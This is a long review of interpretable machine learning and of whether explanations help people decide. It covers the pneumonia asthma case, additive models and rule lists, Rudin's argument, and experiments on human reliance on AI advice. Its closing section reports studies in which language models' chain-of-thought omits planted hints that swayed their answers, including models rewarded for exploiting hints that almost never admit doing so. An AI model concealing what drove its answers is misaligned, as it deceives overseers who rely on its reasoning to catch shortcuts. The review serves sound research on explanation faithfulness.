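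The project rejected the network because of a rule that a different model had learned. On one of the datasets, the rule-learning program found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive.

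The researchers assumed that the network had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining it without asthma as an input, but they worried about the patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The project therefore went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

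More testing on the same kind of data would not have revealed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model scored better if it treated asthma as a good sign.

### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

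Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted chance of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns risk points to every value of one input. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two inputs together, and people can view it as a heat map. In logistic regression, each fⱼ has to be a straight line.

One pairwise term can exactly represent the bank's bonus for having both a job and a clean payment record, which defeated the weighted sum.

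The training program first fits the curves, building each from many small decision trees. It then ranks every possible pair of inputs by how much of the remaining error the pair would explain, and keeps the best few. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, which gave it 56 terms in total.

A doctor can work out a prediction by hand. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If all the other terms are zero, the total is at least −0.85, and the chance of death is at least 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. Unlike SHAP scores, these are the numbers the model itself adds up.

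The table gives each model's AUC on the pneumonia data and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The larger task used data on 296,724 patients, with 3,956 facts about each.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
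| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and almost tied for first on the other. The comparison did not include a neural network, but if the 1990s network beat logistic regression by 0.02, it would have scored about 0.86, roughly the same as the additive model.

One of the 56 graphs showed that asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues proposed either deleting the term or having experts redraw its graph so that asthma raised the risk. They did not report that any doctors had done either.

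Deleting the asthma term is easy, but the model then ignores asthma, even though asthmatic patients are in much more danger if they stay at home. The data can't show how much more, because everyone in the records was in hospital, so whoever redraws the graph has to rely on medical judgement. Retraining the model without asthma could also bring the problem back, since related facts such as wheezing might take over some of its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining can change the remaining graphs.

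The graphs also revealed patterns the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says the old network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease without anyone knowing. If so, the project's researchers were right to worry about what else the network had learned.

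Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and asthmatic patients who get it do die less often.

### Rules in order

A decision list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, trained such lists on 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Of these patients, 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. This is one of the lists:

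| First line that fits the patient | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysed on one side, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

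The order of the lines matters because the 4.6% risk applies only to people aged 70 or under who fit none of the lines above.

The method, called Bayesian rule lists, starts by collecting every condition, or pair of conditions, that holds for at least 10% of the patients. With 4,148 facts about each patient, this left about 2,200 candidates. The program then builds a list and repeatedly tries moving, adding or removing a rule. It favours lists that fit the data, with a built-in preference for short lists and simple conditions.

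The readable lists had an average AUC of 0.756. CHADS₂, a score that doctors can add up by hand from five risk factors, got 0.721, and two standard programs for building decision trees got 0.704. Logistic regression did slightly better than the lists, at 0.767, and a random forest got 0.774. Letham and colleagues matched the forest by averaging over thousands of lists, which scored 0.775, but nobody can read such an average. The single readable list scored about 0.02 lower, which means that out of every 100 pairs of one patient who had a stroke and one who did not, it would put about two more in the wrong order.

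Sometimes a list of rules is the best model. Letham and colleagues also trained their program to recognise when X has won at noughts and crosses. It found all eight winning lines and made no mistakes, while six other methods were between 71% and 99% accurate. The correct answer was itself a short list of rules, so a more complicated model could not have done better.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

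Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind the stroke lists, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should stop using black-box models, even with explanations, for decisions that can seriously harm someone. Some explanations work by imitating the black box. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the black box. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which ones. Even an imitation that always agrees may use different inputs to reach the same answers.

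The usual defence of black boxes is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy *necessarily* comes at the expense of readability, and says that for tables of meaningful facts there is often no significant difference. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate at predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years as this list:

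1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list can be extremely slow, but CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

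Anyone can read this list and object that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man. A judge can also see that it ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores that too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If a clerk has an independent 1% chance of mistyping each answer, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one error.

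The COMPAS example is weaker evidence about accuracy than it seems, because COMPAS is a formula designed by experts, not a trained model. Rudin herself says people could probably read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts gain little accuracy from a secret formula, but not that three rules can match the best neural network.

A better test is the contest that the credit-scoring company FICO held in 2018. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay, and then to explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes. She had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved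 the predictions more than switching algorithms would have.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect that readable models can be accurate. When data is limited, many different models are usually almost as accurate as the best one, and if there are enough of them and they vary enough, at least one is probably simple. She presents this as an unproven theory. By the same reasoning, more data could reduce the number of models that come close to the best, leaving no simple ones among them.

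She proposed two rules for governments. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that readable models can match black boxes, and it would reveal which companies never tried one.

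### Replies to Rudin

The argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that imitate a model. A counterfactual explanation can be exactly right, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered application through it. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals, including that they do not tell a decision-maker how to allow for facts the model leaves out. This limitation matters to a judge, but probably less to an applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan.

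Another reply is that complex models are sometimes more accurate. Two surveys, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) and *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), agree with Rudin that this is not always so. The later one adds that complex models can be more accurate when the true relationship is complicated and there is plenty of well-spread data. This is compatible with Rudin's claim, but it makes the pneumonia and FICO results a poor guide to tasks with far more data.

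People may also fail to understand a model that is readable in principle. The hospital readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients, Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise graphs in current additive models are too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully or check against what they know. He restricts every pairwise term to a single smooth hill shape. On six datasets, his models were about as accurate as additive models with curves only, and close to as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs.

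### Does readability cost accuracy now?

Recent comparisons support Rudin less clearly than the early examples did. In the most favourable one, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data.

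Choosing among readable models is a separate problem. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, two methods usually performed best: the explainable boosting machine, a descendant of the pneumonia model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For choosing between two categories, as in approving a loan, no method was consistently best. They did not test any black boxes, so their results cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model.

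Black boxes have improved much since Rudin wrote. Some of the best are now large networks pretrained on many tables and then applied to new ones. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November, ranks 41 methods by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. On 98 classification datasets, the top pretrained network scored 1,405 and the best linear model 948. On 44 datasets for predicting a quantity, the scores were 1,498 and 793.

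Elo measures how often one method beats another but not by how much, so a method can rate highly by winning often by tiny margins. The leaderboards also report "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over datasets. For the best linear model, this was 31% on classification. If error means one minus the AUC, a 31% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.90, a difference that a bank or a hospital would notice.

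Those two leaderboards put readable models at a disadvantage because the only ones they include are linear. A third leaderboard covers the 51 datasets of the *TabArena* benchmark (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), whose original models included the explainable boosting machine. Black boxes hold the top 30 of its 99 places, though several are versions of the same method.

So an organisation can no longer assume that a readable model will match the best black box on tabular data, but the gap varies between datasets and may be small, because additive models are much more flexible than linear ones. It makes sense to train both and compare them, as Rudin's milder rule would require. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower AUC for a model in which a doctor could spot the asthma problem, since the AUC would not reflect the deaths that the problem could cause.

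### Photographs and language

Readable models need inputs that mean something on their own, such as "has asthma". The brightness of one pixel doesn't, and Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels would explain nothing. For photographs, she describes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images, and the final score is a weighted sum of the resemblances. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. But a neural network still computes the resemblance, so a person can see which two heads it matched without knowing why it scored them as similar.

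Language is harder still, because the effect of a word depends on many others, sometimes pages away, and additive models are weakest when many inputs act together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies this weakness as the trade-off for their readability. Adding terms for combinations of words quickly becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, before counting word order or groups of three. A language model also has to choose each next word from the whole vocabulary, whereas the pneumonia model produces a single number.

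Current attempts therefore tend to keep the neural network and make part of it readable. *XNNTab* (2025) does this for data in tables with a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's internal activity as features, only a few of which are active at once. Its model beat readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and matched black boxes on several, though it was slightly less accurate than boosted trees and a random forest on one. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders on language models, but usually to study a finished model rather than replace it with a readable one. In both cases, someone still has to work out what each feature means, which wasn't necessary for an input like asthma because its meaning was already known.

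## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Explanations improve people's decisions much less than early advocates expected. In most experiments, people who saw an AI system's advice with an explanation did about as well as people who saw the advice alone, and were sometimes more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations have helped when they made a mistake easy to see, or when people could use them to correct the system.

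### Four ways to judge an explanation

In 2016, Dietterich listed three measures of a good explanation: whether users act appropriately, know when to trust the system, and can predict what it will do. He was less sure about a fourth, user satisfaction. He noted that experiments with people are expensive and asked whether cheaper proxies existed.

An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A loan officer who has studied her bank's model may predict its scores accurately but still miss a case where the score is wrong. She may also like the explanations but make the same decisions as before. The experiment with huskies and wolves measured students' trust in the classifier, which fell as it should have, but the students didn't use the classifier to make any decisions.

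### Accepting more advice without deciding better

Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. In each case she either accepts the advice or does the opposite. The table gives invented numbers for how she might behave before and after the bank adds explanations.

| | The model is right (80 cases) | The model is wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
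| She accepts | Good decision: 64 before, 70 after | Overreliance: 10 before, 16 after |
| She rejects | Underreliance: 16 before, 10 after | Good decision: 10 before, 4 after |

With the explanations, she accepts the advice 86 times instead of 74. She still makes 74 good decisions, because the six she gains in the left column cancel the six she loses in the right one. A survey would show that she trusts the model more, and the bank might count that as a success.

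If p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is how often she accepts right advice and b is how often she accepts wrong advice, then

her accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If an explanation raises both a and b by d, her accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d, which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. For example, if the model is right 87% of the time and an explanation makes her accept both good and bad advice 10 percentage points more often, her accuracy rises by 7.4 points, even though she has become no better at telling good advice from bad.

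*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) found that much of the earlier evidence for explanations came from tasks where the AI was better than the people it advised. It listed eight such studies. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time without help and 75% of the time with an AI's advice and explanations, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In all eight studies, every group of people would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice.

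For safety, the right-hand column of the table matters most. A person who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, but she will catch none of its errors.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that LIME or a researcher had picked as influential. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones.

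On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw LIME's explanation of the answer got 88%, which was not a significant difference, and adding the explanation made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Explanations written by a researcher did not do significantly better than LIME's.

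On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on that task, and so learned to rely on it less.

They also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but they still had to find a better answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

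User satisfaction was a poor measure of whether explanations improved accuracy. On the logic questions, 63% of people who saw this adaptive explanation said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### Predicting a model and missing its mistakes

People should catch a model's errors more easily if they can see how it reaches its answers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the model's price.

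Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so transparency worked by Dietterich's prediction measure. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

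The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected this price *less* than people who couldn't. The researchers found the same difference in a second experiment, where they divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States.

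This is a problem for the view that people should simply use readable models. The mistake was visible in the formula, and the apartment's strange layout was on the same screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

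Two later experiments support this suspicion. In one, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected the odd prices as well as anyone else. In the other, some participants saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and the harm from showing the weights essentially disappeared.

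The red message was a manually written warning that a case was unlike those the system was trained on, and it did not explain the model. Dietterich's 2015 grant was meant to automate this kind of warning.

Readability did help the researchers who ran these experiments. They designed the strange apartments by reading the formula and noticing how much it would add for extra bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. Like the researchers who worried about the asthma rule, they were looking for faults in the model as a whole, while their participants had one apartment to price and no particular reason to suspect a fault.

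### Making people think first

Another possibility is that people do not read explanations carefully enough to benefit from them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways to make them think harder. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to choose a substitute for the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested substitutes, with figures for how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of cases, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else, a mistake that was visible in the photograph.

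The analysis included 199 people. Some saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

| Share of people who found the right ingredient to remove | When the AI was wrong | Over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Made to think first | 27% | 57% |

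In the first column, about half the people working alone found the right ingredient, but fewer than one in ten did when they had wrong advice with an explanation. The delays and extra steps cut overreliance from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests people also rejected more good advice. Every group with AI help did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

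Every version with AI advice also had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations or the advice itself misled people. It does show that people could be misled even with an explanation on the screen.

People also caught the AI's mistakes best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose a design by asking customers which one they preferred could easily pick the one that made them most likely to accept an error. The extra steps helped people who enjoy demanding thought make significantly more fully correct choices when the AI was wrong, but the improvement for other people was too small to be significant.

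### What the pooled studies show

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task, so researchers have also combined them in meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average performance divided by how much individuals vary. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

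Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference to either figure. They suggested that researchers put less effort into studying explanations and more into studying how people and AI divide the work.

That advice may go too far. The average effect could be near zero because explanations help on some tasks and do harm on others, which is what the individual experiments found. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that explanations might work differently with different kinds of AI, but had too few studies to check.

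The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. With the AI's help, people went from 55% to 69% on the reviews and from 81% to 90% on the birds. Someone who knows birds can probably tell when the AI has got one wrong.

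A newer meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI) addresses explanations more directly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice improved people's performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

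The most recent results come from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI (AI that produces text or images). AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the October 2026 run drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern is much the same as before. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

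This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. This is the most favourable pooled result for explanations so far, but it is weak evidence that they improve judgement. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so by the formula above, an explanation that only made people accept more advice from a strong AI would produce such a gain.

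*AutoAnalysis* does not report that explanations helped people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with improvement on both comparisons.

Some researchers think these averages understate what people could achieve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have given too little attention to whether people can learn from working with an AI. Bansal and colleagues' results fit this argument. Their participants found out after every question whether they had been right, and with the AI's help they beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. But the experiment did not vary the feedback, so the gains may have come from the people and the AI being similarly skilled.

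### When an explanation is easy to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposed that so many experiments found no benefit because people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves or accepting the answer. If checking the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, people have little reason to check it.

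Five studies tested this with a total of 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its choice by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Solving a maze that size is slow, but checking whether the highlighted path runs into a wall is fairly quick.

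The researchers then varied how hard the explanation was to check. When they wrote the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people overrelied as much as they did with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

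These studies show that people don't inevitably defer to an AI that explains itself. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because the explanation contains a proof. A path that crosses no walls and reaches the exit must be right, however the AI found it. Most explanations of trained models don't prove that the answer is right. If a bank's model gives an applicant's income a score of +0.2, the loan officer can't use that number to check whether the applicant will repay. Even a perfectly faithful score would only describe what the model did.

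The photographs of meals show that having the evidence on the screen isn't enough either. People could have checked whether the AI had missed the bread, but nothing in the explanation directed them to what was missing. The blue line and the red message, by contrast, both pointed to exactly where something was wrong.

### Correcting the system instead of one answer

Veloso's case for explanation relied on people correcting their robots, but most of these experiments let people correct only a single answer. In 2015, researchers tested a program called EluciDebug that let people correct the model. It sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders and showed which words had influenced each decision and how strongly. Users could add words, remove them or drag a bar to change their importance. The explanation showed the model's own weights, so an edit changed the model directly. This avoided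 the problem Dietterich raised in 2016, that an edit to an approximate explanation may not have the intended effect on the model.

The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. The model started with ten labelled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as they could. Forty used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could only label messages by folder.

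| Average | With explanations and editing | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Final score of the model (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Understanding of the model (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with the full program produced a better model from about a quarter as many labelled messages. They also understood the model better, which the researchers tested by asking them why it would put certain messages in one folder or the other. The program succeeded on two of Dietterich's measures, prediction and right action.

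The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from understanding the model and how much from having a faster way to change it, because the comparison group lacked both the explanations and the editing tools. The model also used only a few words. When the researchers retrained both groups' models on every word in the labelled messages, the comparison group's scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because that group had labelled many more messages. Most people in both groups never understood that the number of messages in each folder also affected the predictions, though the full program had a chart of it.

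Still, the explanations had a better chance to help here than in the apartment experiments, because the participants were looking for faults, could see at once what a change had done, and were correcting the model itself, not just one answer. A single correction usually made a small difference, but the improvements added up. An engineer debugging a model has the same advantages, unlike a customer who reads one explanation of a refused loan.

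### Explanations written by language models

Language models have made it easy to get a fluent paragraph of reasons for almost any answer. By the standard of the maze studies, this is the wrong format, because a paragraph takes effort to check and the reasons for a wrong answer can sound as good as those for a right one. An early example is the arguments that Bansal and colleagues wrote for wrong answers to logic questions. People who saw them did worse when the AI was wrong.

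*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier experiments found the same problem with explanations in ordinary language. People tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or consistent. The paper proposes giving a supporting explanation only when a user's trust is low, because she is then more likely to reject good advice and may also read the explanation more critically. It hypothesizes that this would reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance. In the loan officer's table, this would move more cases in the left column than in the right.

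Highlighting selected parts of an explanation may also help. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which studies how to present a language model's analysis of another AI's recommendation, cites an experiment in which highlighting only the parts that matched the user's own reasoning reduced overreliance. This may be because a user who finds little of her own reasoning in the explanation can tell that she and the AI disagree, and so has a reason to look again.

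*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) looks at the sources a model gives and inconsistencies in what it writes, as well as its explanations. Sources are promising because they can work like the wall in the maze: a reader who opens one can see whether it supports the answer, without having to trust the model's account of its reasons. But the experiments with meals and mazes suggest that many people won't open them unless checking is quick or they would lose something by being wrong.

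## Can today's language models explain their own decisions?

Language models can give fluent reasons for almost any decision, but the reasons are often incomplete and sometimes false. When researchers planted a known influence on a model's answer, the model's written reasoning left it out in a tenth to three quarters of cases, depending on the model and how the researchers counted. Researchers have trained models to describe their own workings with some success, but the descriptions still contain invented details.

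A conversation with a language model looks a lot like what Veloso wanted from her robots in 2015. A person can ask "why?" in ordinary words, ask for more detail, and get an answer that fits the question. But CoBot's answers came from a map and a route. A language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, one word at a time, after learning from a vast number of examples of people explaining things. Nothing in that process forces the explanation to match how the model actually reached its decision.

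### Reasons before the answer and after it

Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan application. The bank could ask for a decision and then ask for the reasons, but those reasons would come too late to have influenced the decision. Or it could have the model write out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. That reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model produces its decision, so it can affect the result. The application is still there too, so there are two routes to the decision:

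application → reasoning → decision

application → decision

The applicant's postcode might affect the decision entirely through the direct route, while the reasoning mentions only her income. The direct route might even determine the decision by itself, in which case the reasoning has no effect.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud. Thinking out loud often gives some insight into how people reach a conclusion, and what they say feeds back into their reasoning. A chain of thought is also "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences, whereas researchers have to interpret the numbers inside a network. Chalmers thinks its most important limitation is that it is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

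Many current systems are reasoning models, which developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before every answer. If the answer includes a short explanation, a user who reads only the answer sees an explanation that the model wrote after doing most of its reasoning.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers usually can't check a model's stated reasons because they don't know the real ones. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues got around this by planting a reason themselves. They gave language models difficult reasoning questions and biased the prompts towards one answer, either by suggesting it was right or by including worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The models' answers moved towards the favoured option, but their reasoning did not mention the bias.

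Those models are old, and nobody had trained them to reason at length, but later work found the same problem in reasoning models. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, even though a hint had demonstrably affected its answer.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a larger test in 2025. Its researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

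Anthropic's researchers also trained models with rewards for exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints much more, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is the most troubling of the results for safety, because developers would particularly want an explanation to reveal when a model had learned a shortcut to a high score.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. It works like this:

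1. Ask a model a question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases that pass step 4 divided by the number that pass step 3.

Young used 498 questions to collect 10,276 cases in which a text hint had changed a model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning. The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

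DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints in Young's test, almost twice the 39% Anthropic reported for a model of the same name. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two tests. So neither figure is a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

### What counts as mentioning the hint?

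Young counted in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning *depended on* the hint. The second method began by searching for telltale words, such as "professor", and accepted any match. A panel of three language models then judged only the cases without a match.

| Hint | Judged to depend on it | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
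| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the two methods is widest for the professor's opinion. A model might mention the opinion in its chain of thought, write that it will solve the problem independently, and then build a weak argument for the professor's option. The word search counts that as faithful, although the reasoning misrepresents how much the opinion mattered. The two methods can also rank models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the word search and seventh by the judge. Young did not check either method against human labels, so it is hard to tell which is more accurate.

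The lowest rate in the table may be too low. Young also tried moving the wrong option to the top of the list, which changed only 186 answers to that option. Some of those changes were probably accidental, since any change to a prompt can change a close decision. If about 186 of the 650 cases with the "earlier conversation" hint were also accidental, then in those 186 there was no influence from the hint for the reasoning to mention. Excluding them would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

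Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the working, so the model may have to write something about it, while a helpful hint can go unmentioned in reasoning that looks entirely sound.

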